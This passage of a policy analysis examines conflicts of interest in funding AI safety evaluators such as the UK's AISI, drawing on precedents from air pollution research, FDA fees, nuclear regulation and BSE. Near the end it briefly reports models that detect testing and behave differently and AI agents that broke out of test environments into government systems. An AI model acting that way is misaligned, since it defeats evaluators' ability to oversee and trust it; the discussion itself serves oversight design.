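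The companies give too little cash to make AISI depend on it. OpenAI's one-off gift is less than a tenth of what AISI spends in a year, and it goes to outside researchers. AISI would lose far more if OpenAI stopped providing models before release. A gift also doesn't guarantee access. Kelly reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, though it had backed the fund for over a year by then.

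A few months after OpenAI's gift, the safety document for its GPT-5.6 model credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities. This is some evidence against a cosy relationship, but it is limited because developers usually welcome the discovery of vulnerabilities they can fix before release. A case in which AISI publicly contradicted a donor's claim that a model was safe would be a better test.

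The ministers who oversee AISI may feel more grateful to donors than its testers do. In the February press release, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, called the support from OpenAI and Microsoft "invaluable". A minister who has just thanked a company for its help with AI safety will find it awkward to announce that the company's model is dangerous. AISI tests new models from the same few companies all year, so it can't avoid the problem by refusing gifts from a company while testing its model.

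#### Gifts of computing and access

The more recent gifts are much larger and mostly consist of computing power. In October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, promised British AI safety researchers computing capacity worth $250 million over the coming years. Researchers will use some of it to test AI agents, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026). At the exchange rate of OpenAI's gift, the $250 million is about £187 million, more than the £120 million for AISI in the government's AI security spending package that month.

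Ten days later the government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. As Stan points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the companies' share consists of computing and model credits, access to models and technical support, rather than cash.

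The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government hasn't asked it to evaluate the companies' models, so the conflict is weaker than at AISI. But the same government runs AISI, and the two companies could contribute twice as much to the lab as the taxpayer does.

Credits also have drawbacks that cash doesn't. Credits with a face value of £100 may cost the company much less to provide, so the public overestimates its generosity. Researchers can't spend them on a rival's product, which may lead them to study the donor's models or build tools around them. The credits are also useful only while the company keeps the service running, so it can do more damage by pulling out halfway through a project than a donor who has already paid. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) put "questions over digital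 sovereignty" in its headline, and the later gifts make those questions more pressing.

### Researchers who want company money or access later

Suppose a university team wins an Alignment Project grant and finds that a safety method used by Anthropic fails under realistic conditions. Nobody from Anthropic chose the project or has the right to stop the paper. The team may still soften its conclusion, because its next study needs early access to an Anthropic model, one member hopes to work at Anthropic, and the company may pay for another round of grants.

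Banning company money from the Alignment Project, including Anthropic's, would leave most of this pressure in place, because AI companies also employ many of the researchers in the field, run their own grant schemes and decide who may study unreleased models. Company backing adds to the pressure mainly by making public money less of an alternative to company money. A researcher who has annoyed Anthropic should be able to apply to AISI without wondering whether Anthropic will score the application.

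Pooling the donors' money would help a little, since no team could then identify a particular company as its sponsor. Access matters more. If a company has to give any qualified team the same access on published terms, and an outside body decides who qualifies, researchers risk less by publishing a critical paper.

### The Health Effects Institute

An intermediary funder is a separate body that takes money from agencies or companies and chooses and oversees the research itself. One example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution. EPA and car and engine makers set it up in 1980, after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to make manufacturers responsible for any health risks from their new emission controls. EPA and the companies each needed research that the other would accept.

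EPA and the motor industry each pay half of the Health Effects Institute's core budget (Heierbacher, 2010, *Health Effects Institute (United States)*). By 1986 the industry's half came from 24 manufacturers. The institute's founding chairman was Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor President Nixon had dismissed during the Watergate scandal, so neither EPA nor the industry could easily claim him as an ally.

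According to a presentation by the Health Effects Institute, the head of EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the institute's board. The board then appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. Sponsors can comment on the five-year research plan, as can outside scientists and campaign groups, but they take no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating studies.

The Research Committee holds competitions, picks the winners and oversees the work. When a team submits its final report, the Review Committee examines the methods and conclusions. The Review Committee's members had no part in choosing the study, which deals with self-review inside the institute. The institute publishes every result, positive or negative, in one volume with the Review Committee's commentary.

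| | Health Effects Institute | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Independent non-profit | AISI, which tests donors' models |
| Donors' role in setting priorities | Consulted on a five-year plan | No stated role, but an OpenAI board member is an adviser |
| Who chooses projects | Research Committee, without donors | Panels with unnamed members; each funder may also score |
| Who reviews finished work | Separate Review Committee | The Alignment Project team checks final reports |
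| Publication | All results, with commentary | Any restrictions decided case by case |

#### Checking the Six Cities study

The institute's best-known work was a check on research that it hadn't funded. When EPA set its first limits on fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs, in 1997, it relied heavily on two studies. In the Six Cities study, Harvard researchers followed about 8,100 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. A larger study, based on volunteers recruited by the American Cancer Society, found that death rates were 17 per cent higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least.

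The new limits would cost industry billions of dollars. Companies and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality. Critics replied that the government was basing an expensive rule on numbers nobody could check. Harvard then asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society also opened its data.

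The institute appointed an expert panel to oversee the work and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through a competition. The team checked a sample of the computer records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, then tried to reproduce the published figures. It found some mistakes, including one that had cut short the follow-up of some people in the Six Cities study, but correcting them made almost no difference. The 26 per cent figure rose to 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 48), and the 17 per cent figure rose to 18 per cent (10 to 26).

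Krewski's team then tested the results by using different statistical models and adding factors that the original researchers had left out, such as local income and climate. It also accounted for similarities between neighbouring cities. The link between particles and deaths mostly held.

The team also found that the link between particles and deaths was strongest among people with the least education and weak or absent among the best educated, for reasons the data couldn't explain. In the American Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also linked to deaths, and adding it to the models weakened the link with particles. The institute's reviewers thought sulphur dioxide might be standing in for other pollutants that accompany it.

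The results, published in 2000, are good evidence that the institute's structure works. Car makers paid half of its core budget, yet it confirmed findings that supported tighter limits on pollution. It hadn't paid for the original studies, so it had no stake in defending them. The critics also got a hostile set of calculations by people Harvard hadn't chosen, which Harvard could not have given them.

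Still, this is one famous case, and EPA, the other main sponsor, got the answer it wanted. The reanalysis also couldn't remove the weaknesses of comparing cities, such as unmeasured differences between their residents. The political dispute continued, and in 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed EPA for the data from the same two studies.

#### Criticisms and limits

The institute was slow to produce results. Six years after it opened, GAO's 1986 review *Air Quality Standards* counted only four completed projects, with 49 under way at an estimated cost of $15 million. The Six Cities reanalysis took about three years, and a state evaluator would need a second opinion on a benchmark much sooner than that.

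The sponsors also keep some influence. Because both sides must accept the board, either can block a candidate it considers too hostile, which probably favours cautious people. The arrangement protects the public best when the sponsors disagree, because consultation on the five-year plan gives car makers and EPA a chance to steer the institute away from a topic that neither wants to pursue.

EPA and the car makers wanted opposite things from air pollution research, so each watched for signs that the institute they jointly funded was favouring the other. The main difficulty in copying this arrangement for AI is that a government hoping AI will bring investment may want much the same findings as the companies do. The UK government, for instance, promotes alignment research partly as a way to build trust and speed up adoption. If both funders would welcome reassurance, splitting the funding equally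 doesn't guarantee that the institute will be impartial. Adding a sponsor with the opposite interest, such as insurers who would have to pay for an AI disaster, might restore some of the mutual scrutiny.

Car makers also can't stop anyone from measuring the air, so a researcher who loses the institute's support can still collect data with a rooftop monitor. But researchers can't study an unreleased AI model unless the company gives them access. An intermediary for AI would therefore need guaranteed access to models in addition to funding.

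The institute's income isn't secure either. EPA's half comes out of the agency's own budget, so an administration that dislikes air pollution rules could cut it, and the institute would then have to shrink or rely more on industry. In August 2025 the Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) still described joint funding from government and industry, and so did its website when advertising the 2026 conference, but neither gives the amount EPA was paying.

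The institute has since used the same model for oil and gas. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists EPA, ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and a private foundation, and states that the programme selects and reviews research independently of its sponsors. The foundation's support gives the programme a little protection if EPA or the companies stop funding it.

### Compulsory fees and voluntary gifts

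A company can stop donating if it dislikes a finding, and everyone knows this, but it must pay a legally required fee regardless of what the agency finds. Compulsory fees are clearly better in this respect, though companies may still bargain over the terms.

The FDA's drug fees are the most studied example. In the early 1990s the agency had too few staff to review new drugs quickly. Under a 1992 law, a company pays a fee when it applies to sell a drug, whether or not the FDA approves it. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs.

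The fee law expires every five years, most recently in 2022 and next in September 2027. Before each renewal, FDA negotiates with the drug industry over what the agency will do with the money, then sends Congress the resulting package. FDA's central promise is speed, and it aims to finish 90 per cent of standard reviews of new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, and priority reviews within six. No single company can punish FDA by withholding its fee, but the industry as a whole regularly discusses with FDA how the agency should work.

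These talks affected what the FDA could afford to do. For the first ten years, it could spend the fees on reviewing applications, which gave companies the faster approvals they wanted, but not on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale.

#### Whether the fees made FDA more lenient

Reviews did get much faster after 1992. The evidence on safety is mixed.

- GAO reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn 3.1 per cent of new drugs for safety reasons among those approved in the years before the fees, and 3.5 per cent among those approved afterwards. With so few withdrawals, the difference could easily be due to chance.
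- Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014), in *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals*, found a larger gap. They estimated that within 16 years of approval, about 27 of every 100 drugs approved after the law would be withdrawn or get FDA's strongest warning, compared with 21 of every 100 approved before it.
- Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, looked within the fee period. Drugs that FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed how the team had classified some drugs. The team revised its data but stood by its conclusion.
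- Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, weighed faster access against the harm from unsafe drugs. They estimated that quicker approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and cost at most 56,000.

Comparisons of drugs before and after 1992 can't isolate the effect of the fees, because doctors also changed how they reported side effects, companies developed different kinds of drugs, and the FDA became more willing to issue strong warnings. Carpenter's comparison avoids most of this problem, but it measures the effect of deadlines. Congress could impose either deadlines or industry fees without the other.

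There is also no group of similar drugs whose makers paid nothing, apart from small companies with waivers, so nobody has cleanly tested whether industry payment makes FDA's reviewers more lenient. The best-supported worry is about the promises that came with the money. Philipson's estimate suggests that the bargain may have been worth making anyway, since people also die when approval of a good drug is delayed.

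A government can charge companies a levy without promising them faster reviews in return, as FDA's tobacco fees show. Congress fixed the total, which has been $712 million a year since fiscal 2019, and manufacturers pay according to their market share. Italy's levy on drug promotion worked in a similar way, although the government could choose not to spend the money on research.

#### A levy on AI companies

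Deadlines could harm an AI evaluator's work as much as lenient testing. If companies paid AISI for each model and AISI promised results within three weeks, its staff might drop the tests that take longest, such as uplift studies with human participants. A fee for each test would also give companies a reason to avoid voluntary testing. A levy based on revenue or on the computing power used to train models would avoid both problems, because a company would owe the same amount however many of its models AISI tested.

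AISI has no legal powers, so Parliament would have to impose any levy and decide how to charge companies that are mostly American. There is a precedent in the EU, which charges the largest online platforms an annual fee for supervising them, capped at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. But the US government has objected to European rules on its technology companies, and a British government that wanted to keep those companies' investment might set the levy low or drop it.

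Until there is a levy, a voluntary gift can be made more like one. A company could pay several years of contributions into an independent fund upfront, with no right to take the money back and no say in how the fund spends it. The company could then punish an unwelcome finding only by refusing to give again when the money ran out. This is harder to arrange with credits and model access, because the company has to keep providing them.

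## Separating the research funder from the evaluator or regulator

A compulsory levy would make it harder for AI companies to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding, but AISI would still judge models with tests it had paid for. A more radical remedy is to give its research budget to another body. Governments have broken up several agencies in the name of independence, but most of these cases are not precedents for this remedy because they did not separate research funding from evaluation or regulation.

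### Three ways to divide an agency

A government can separate promoting an industry from regulating it. A ministry that wants farmers to sell more beef has a reason to play down a disease in cattle, but officials in a separate food safety agency don't, at least as part of their job.

Another option is to separate assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. For example, scientists estimate how likely people are to catch a disease from beef, and ministers decide whether to ban some cuts. If the same people do both, someone worried about the cost of a ban may start to doubt the evidence for it.

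The remedy for AISI would be to have a separate body, such as a research council, choose and fund the projects that produce new tests. AISI would only run the tests.

These problems can occur separately. AISI belongs to a department that also wants AI investment, and this would still be true if AISI stopped awarding grants.

The case for taking research away from the evaluator has three premises:

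1. When one person is in charge of both the research funding and the evaluations, that person's stake in the research affects the evaluations.
2. Moving the funding to another body removes the stake.
3. The evaluator gains more in independence than it loses in expertise.

A firewall between funding and evaluation staff inside one agency may not be enough, since both groups still depend on the same chief for money and promotion.

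### The US Atomic Energy Commission

The best-documented case of a research funder and a regulator under the same head comes from nuclear power. A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both promote and regulate the industry. According to the law journal article *Energy Reorganization Act*, commissioning research was part of the AEC's promotional work.

Five commissioners ran the AEC. Under them, a regulatory staff reviewed applications to build and operate reactors, while the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, headed by Milton Shaw, developed new ones. Shaw's division also controlled research on reactor safety. The regulatory staff needed the results but could only request experiments.

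#### The emergency cooling tests

A reactor's core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel is still decaying. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the core could start to melt within minutes unless an emergency system flooded it again. Engineers had relied on the building around the reactor to contain the radioactivity, but in 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that the building might not hold if the core melted. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

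Shaw's priority was the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. This reduced funding for safety research on ordinary reactors, according to *Reactor Safety*, an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator. Annual spending fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while safety research on breeders took a growing share of the budget.

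Shaw was only partly to blame. The commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw them also wanted the breeder quickly, and the company running the main test programme managed it badly. White House budget officials asked why the AEC needed more money for safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe, a question that is awkward for any agency that studies the reliability of its own approvals.

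In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling for nuclear reactors. They heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the new water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break. The computer programs that engineers used to design these systems had not predicted this result. The tests didn't prove that a real system would fail, because a commercial reactor had a core 144 inches long and more paths for the water to take.

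Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee also reported that, in an accident, the metal tubes that held the fuel might swell by more than 100 per cent and block the flow of water. Industry experiments had put the limit at 60 per cent.

The AEC tried to withhold the Idaho results, even from Congress. Harold Price, who ran the regulatory staff, also wanted no public discussion until a task force had reported. His staff had already let companies build reactors that depended on emergency cooling, so they would have had past decisions to defend no matter who paid for the research.

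The Washington Post published the story on 26 May 1971. Within weeks the AEC issued interim safety criteria, which allowed the fuel tubes to reach 2,300°F (1,260°C) in an accident. The NRC history concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons and could otherwise have waited for more test data.

#### The hearings of 1972

Challenges from the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups led the AEC to hold public hearings, which took 135 days. In *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a critical account written soon after the hearings, Primack and von Hippel (1974) report that the AEC had cancelled the Oak Ridge experiments in June 1971, shortly after the troublesome results began to appear. One of the scientists responsible, P. L. Rittenhouse, told the hearings that many colleagues shared his doubts about the criteria. When asked to back this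 up, he read out 28 names.

J. Curtis Haire managed the safety research in Idaho for a contractor. He testified that Shaw's office reviewed his laboratory's reports before publication and had made the lab remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for cooling systems. He said the office wasn't correcting technical mistakes, and he believed it wanted to avoid public questions. When a lawyer asked Shaw whether this was censorship, Shaw more or less agreed, but argued that reports should contain facts and leave out speculation.

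Haire later lost his post, though the AEC denied that this was a reprisal. The AEC also moved Morris Rosen to an advisory job. Rosen, a regulatory official, had criticised the criteria before they came out. Oak Ridge's director could protect staff who had displeased Shaw only by transferring them to work that Shaw didn't control.

A head shared by two offices can evidently pass one office's stake in an outcome to the other, and control of the budget makes this easy. The head may not need to give an order. According to the NRC history, the AEC's developers did not interfere directly in licensing, but regulatory officials knew what the developers wanted and took it into account.

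The AEC's stake, however, was in the success of nuclear power. If Shaw had mainly wanted to protect research he had paid for, he would have defended the Idaho and Oak Ridge experiments. Instead he played down the results, and his agency ended the work at Oak Ridge. The case is therefore strong evidence against letting a promoter control safety research, but weak evidence about an evaluator whose only stake is in its own tests.

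#### A research office for the new regulator

President Ford signed a law breaking up the AEC on 11 October 1974. Its two successors opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development.

Congress had to decide which agency would get the safety research. Under the original bill, the regulator would have had to use the development agency's staff or outside contractors. In *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations rejected this, arguing that the regulator could not be fully separate from the development agency without its own research staff and programmes. The committee expected most of the AEC's 54 managers of reactor safety research to move to the new regulator.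 Budget officials expected research to take about $53 million of the regulator's $125 million operating budget in the first year.

The final law gave the NRC a research office. Congress had just learned that one agency had underfunded, edited and cancelled inconvenient safety research. It responded by giving the regulator more control over research, which is the opposite of what advocates of a separate funder recommend.

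The NRC still depended on others to do its research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations explained that contractors carried out all of it, mostly in government laboratories that would now belong to the development agency. The NRC could choose and pay for the experiments, but it did not own most of the equipment.

The break-up of the AEC didn't end self-review either. In 1972 the AEC had commissioned Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study the chance of a severe reactor accident, and some of its own staff had helped him. The final report came out under the NRC in October 1975. It concluded that nuclear power was much less risky than hazards such as fires, dam failures and plane crashes. Critics inside and outside the NRC objected that the study had missed many of the ways an accident could happen, and that its data didn't support its executive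 summary.

NRC's *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975* records that the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979. That was more than three years after publication and about two months before half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. (The emergency cooling there started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow to a trickle.)

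The second premise is therefore too simple. The NRC had no role in promoting nuclear power, and its predecessor, the AEC, had ordered the study, but the NRC still had a published conclusion to defend. An AI evaluator that adopted a research council's benchmark would be in a similar position within a year or two. The NRC did eventually retract its endorsement, which the AEC's record gave little reason to expect.

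### BSE and Britain's agriculture ministry

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, emerged in Britain in 1986, and in 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a form of it. Throughout that decade, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) sponsored farming and the food industry while sharing responsibility for food safety with the health department. In *MAFFs role fatally flawed*, Champness (1997) reported that Erik Millstone, a science policy researcher at Sussex University, thought MAFF should never have had both jobs. Millstone thought the arrangement had also been a disaster for the egg and beef industries it was supposed to help.

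The official inquiry, chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. According to The Caterer's *Conservatives misjudged risks of BSE*, it concluded that the government had not lied to the public or put farmers' interests before consumers'. This doesn't fit the usual story of a ministry captured by farmers. Officials sincerely thought the risk to people was remote, but they mistakenly became preoccupied with preventing a panic. They kept insisting that beef was safe even after BSE had spread to other animals, which made it more plausible that humans could catch it.

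An independent food agency could make the same mistake, since its staff might also distrust the public. But a panic about beef would have hurt the farmers MAFF sponsored, so the ministry had more reason than most to fear one. The inquiry's finding about motives doesn't rule out an influence that the officials didn't notice.

#### Research money and cattle data

MAFF was the largest public funder of BSE research but not the only one, so a scientist it turned down could apply elsewhere. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reports that the government spent more than £60 million on BSE and related diseases between 1987 and 1996, including £37.9 million from MAFF. Public research councils provided £27.4 million, according to a Japanese translation of the inquiry's report published by ALIC, a farming agency.

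The epidemiologist Roy Anderson told the BSE inquiry that getting access to parts of MAFF's BSE database was still a struggle in 1997. Times Higher Education's *Too secret...too late* reports his evidence that the ministry refused information even after the government's chief scientist and the chair of its BSE advisory committee had asked for it. MAFF regarded the size and location of herds as confidential. This is one witness's account, but according to The Independent, the inquiry itself found that a culture of secrecy had impeded the collection of data on how far BSE had spread.

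The agriculture minister, Nick Brown, told Parliament in February 2001 that scientific advice had sometimes not reflected all the facts known to the government (Hansard 2001). An MP then asked whether senior civil servants had pressured scientists to suppress data. Brown replied that Lord Phillips had made no such finding.

A separate research funder would have done little about any of this. A research council could have paid for more studies of the epidemic without getting anyone access to MAFF's database. Secrecy also weakened the research that was done. The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy* reports that, between 1990 and 1996, new findings reached the government but not the wider scientific community, which might have found flaws in them.

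The inquiry criticised the advisory committee, SEAC, on different grounds. Its members had expected to give scientific advice, but ministers asked them for policy advice on almost every decision about BSE. This let ministers present a political choice as the experts' conclusion. It also gave the experts policies to defend, which probably made it harder for them to revisit their assumptions. According to Times Higher Education, one assumption that should have been questioned was about how little infected material could transmit the disease. SEAC is better evidence for separating scientific assessment from policy decisions than for moving the research budget.

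#### Two designs for a food agency

Britain and the EU both created new food agencies after BSE, and they divided the work differently.

In 1997, the nutritionist Philip James drew up a plan for Britain's new government. He proposed that a new agency take over the food safety work of the agriculture ministry (MAFF), including policy, expert assessment, surveillance and research (text kept by the University of Reading). Jack Cunningham, then agriculture minister, told Parliament that there was wide support for separating food safety from sponsorship of farming and the food industry (Hansard (1998)). *The Food Standards Agency* (UK Government), which set out the government's plans, also promised that the agency could publish its advice. The agency opened in 2000, separating food safety from the promotion of industry, but it still both commissions food safety research and uses the results in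 its own assessments.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), set up in 2002, assesses risks, while the European Commission and the member states decide what to allow. EFSA commissions some studies and collects data, but the Commission runs the EU's main research programmes, and companies supply most of the studies of their own products.

EFSA therefore has less of a stake in research than Britain's agency does. But it has to rely on other people's research, which was the complaint in the campaign over glyphosate. The EU has since let the Commission ask EFSA to order studies that check disputed evidence, so even an agency set up to keep assessment separate has needed some research money.

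### The closure of EPA's research office

Until recently, EPA kept much of its science apart from its rule-making. Its Office of Research and Development, with about 1,500 staff, studied pollution and health, while other offices wrote the rules on air, water and chemicals. One of the research office's programmes, the Integrated Risk Information System, judged how dangerous individual chemicals were, and EPA and other agencies used its conclusions when regulating. EPA therefore partly separated research from its use and assessment from decisions, although everyone answered to the same administrator.

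On 2 May 2025 EPA administrator Lee Zeldin announced a plan to move the scientists in the Office of Research and Development into the offices that write rules. He also announced a smaller Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, which would "align research" and put science at the forefront of EPA's rule-making, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025). In July EPA said it would eliminate the Office of Research and Development and cut thousands of jobs across the agency, the Associated Press' *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs* (2025) reported.

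The new office opened within the administrator's office on 19 October 2025. On 13 February 2026, EPA notified Congress that it was eliminating the old one. E&E News' *EPA to formally shutter research branch* (2026) quotes an internal email telling the remaining employees that they would be notified of their new posts in March. A spokeswoman said that this last step involved no layoffs or site closures. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) found it unclear what would happen to the chemical risk programme.

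#### Supporters and critics

EPA argues that scientists are more useful close to the people who need their work. The argument has some merit, because someone drafting a limit on a chemical in drinking water may need an answer within a week, and a separate research office has its own projects and timetable. Zeldin also expected to save about $750 million. Environmental Health News' *EPA plan to dismantle research office raises alarm about politicizing science* reports that Steve Milloy, an industry advocate, welcomed the closure of the laboratory where EPA had studied people breathing polluted air.

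One of critics' two complaints concerns independence. Willson, Bogardus and Borst (2025), in *EPA finalizes reorganization of research office*, reported that staff feared political meddling in their research. A toxicologist who thinks a draft rule underestimates a chemical's risks may now have to tell the manager responsible for the draft. Placing the new office under the administrator has a similar drawback, because it brings research closer to the political appointee with the most to lose from an inconvenient result.

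The other complaint is about capacity. Former officials warned that EPA would lose research on extreme heat, fine particles and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Senate appropriators called the changes "appalling" and ordered a halt in 2025, but EPA went ahead. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the administration's treatment of science "disastrous" in the committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Lofgren and Amo Slam EPA for Elimination of Office* (2026).

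Lofgren is a political opponent of the administration, and former officials can be expected to defend their old office. No one can yet show that EPA's rules have become worse, since a rule can take years to write. But the closure does support the first premise, because the head of the agency could dissolve the research office even though it had its own management and laboratories. If Congress had put the scientists in an independent institute, Zeldin would have needed more than a reorganisation plan to move them.

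The critics' two complaints call for different remedies. An independent institute would address the complaint about meddling, but it wouldn't help EPA's rule-writers understand the science, and it would leave them with fewer colleagues who did. A larger budget for the offices that write rules would address the other complaint but not the meddling.

### How much expertise a split would cost

The third premise, that independence is worth the lost expertise, can be put in rough numbers. An evaluator might have 100 tests with serious faults. If it funds research, it might find 80 of the faults, because its staff know how such tests go wrong, but admit only 70 per cent of those it finds. It would then correct 56 tests. With no research budget, it might admit 90 per cent of the faults it finds but find only 60, and so correct 54 tests. It would have to find at least 63 to correct more tests than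 it would if it funded research.

These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result. They still show that an agency gains little from candour if it can't find its mistakes. None of the agencies above measured either rate before and after its reorganisation, so nobody knows whether the premise holds.

The next best evidence is what governments chose to do after a failure.

| Body | Promotes the industry? | Assesses risk or decides? | Commissions research it uses? |
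|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, until 1975 | Yes | Both | Yes, through its reactor developers |
| NRC | No | Both | Yes |
| UK agriculture ministry, until 2000 | Yes | Both, with outside experts | Yes |
| UK Food Standards Agency | No | Assesses and advises on policy | Yes |
| EFSA | No | Assesses | Some |
| EPA, before and after the closure | No | Both | Yes |

The break-up of the AEC and the reform of British food safety both separated the regulator from the industry's promoter without taking research away from the regulator. The Senate committee and James both wanted the regulator to have its own research. The legislators could have been wrong, and they were reacting to scandals about promotion. They might have decided differently after a scandal about an agency that relied too heavily on its own tests.

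The evidence for separating a regulator from a promoter is still stronger than the evidence for separating it from research. The AEC hearings produced sworn testimony about edited reports and a record of cancelled experiments. The BSE evidence is weaker, because the inquiry did not find that MAFF had favoured farmers. There is no comparable case of a regulator with nothing to promote doing serious harm by clinging to a method it had funded. The closest is the Rasmussen study, which the NRC itself corrected, though slowly.

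A safety body that has expertise but no control over research may not get the research it asks for, as happened to the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. This panel of outside experts had no reactors to promote and no experiments of its own to defend. For years before the Idaho results, it asked for realistic tests of emergency cooling. It also asked for research into what a melted core would do. Shaw's division ignored much of this advice, and the committee had no money to commission the work itself. An AI evaluator that gave up its research budget could end up in the same position unless it had a guaranteed say in what the new funder paid for.

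## How well these remedies fit AI oversight

An AI evaluator would find these remedies harder to use than drug, food or pollution regulators do. Those regulators can usually find scientists who don't work for the industry, and they eventually get some idea of whether a test was right from patient outcomes or air monitoring.

### Conditions peculiar to AI

Few people can test a frontier model well. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of the companies that make these models. Even evaluators who take no company money often share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with the people whose work they check, so both groups may overlook the same problems.

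These ties can form quickly, so a reviewer with nothing to declare may have a conflict of interest within months. The contributors' notes in Ziosi (2026), *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, show that by publication one contributor had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and two to Coefficient Giving.

AISI's access to models is also insecure. FDA can keep a drug off the market until the company hands over its data, but AISI can only ask companies for their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI got its access back 17 days after news broke that the White House had asked companies to withhold new models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that companies submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. A 17-day interruption would take up more than half of that period. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.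 Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which discusses this proposal, notes that companies now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. An outside reviewer checking an evaluator's work would also need the companies' permission.

Models also improve faster than anyone can validate the tests. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that their "time horizon" on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year:

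2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10.

If a validation study takes a year, the evaluator will be using its results on models that can do much longer tasks than the models in the study could. A model's danger doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's internal workings and training records doesn't solve this. By contrast, most of the more than 1,250 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by early 2025 are narrow systems whose performance its staff can still assess. Rost compared only six systems of oversight and was the only person rating them, so the claim that disclosure works less well as models become more capable is a hypothesis. Even if that hypothesis is wrong, a test that worked on last year's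 model may fail on a new one that detects the test.

Evaluators have few observed outcomes to check their tests against. Suppose an evaluator has called 20 models safe and none has caused a disaster. If each model actually had a 14 per cent chance of causing one, the evaluator would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A clean record with 20 models is therefore good evidence only that the failure rate is below about one in seven. The evidence is weaker if several of the models come from one company and have similar weaknesses.

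Evaluators now have more cases to learn from in cybersecurity. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. But Britain doesn't require companies to report such incidents, so an evaluator may never hear about the ones that would show its test was wrong. For biological weapons, everyone hopes there will never be enough cases to check a test against.

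Secrecy makes it harder to find reviewers. The Council on Foreign Relations piece, whose authors include a former chief AI officer of the NSA, points out that an AI evaluator's findings can be valuable to an enemy. An evaluator with early access to every company's models would also be a prime target for spies. Reviewers may therefore need security clearances, but few people are suitable for the work and many of them don't have one.

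### Six remedies compared

The ratings below assume that the evaluator has to act now, with the experts available and no legal right to test models.

| Remedy | What would work for AI | What AI makes harder | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another body selects research projects | Keeps the evaluator and donors from choosing friendly teams; grant reviewers don't need unreleased models | Few reviewers have no ties to the companies or the evaluator; competitions take months | Good for grants, poor for urgent repairs to tests |
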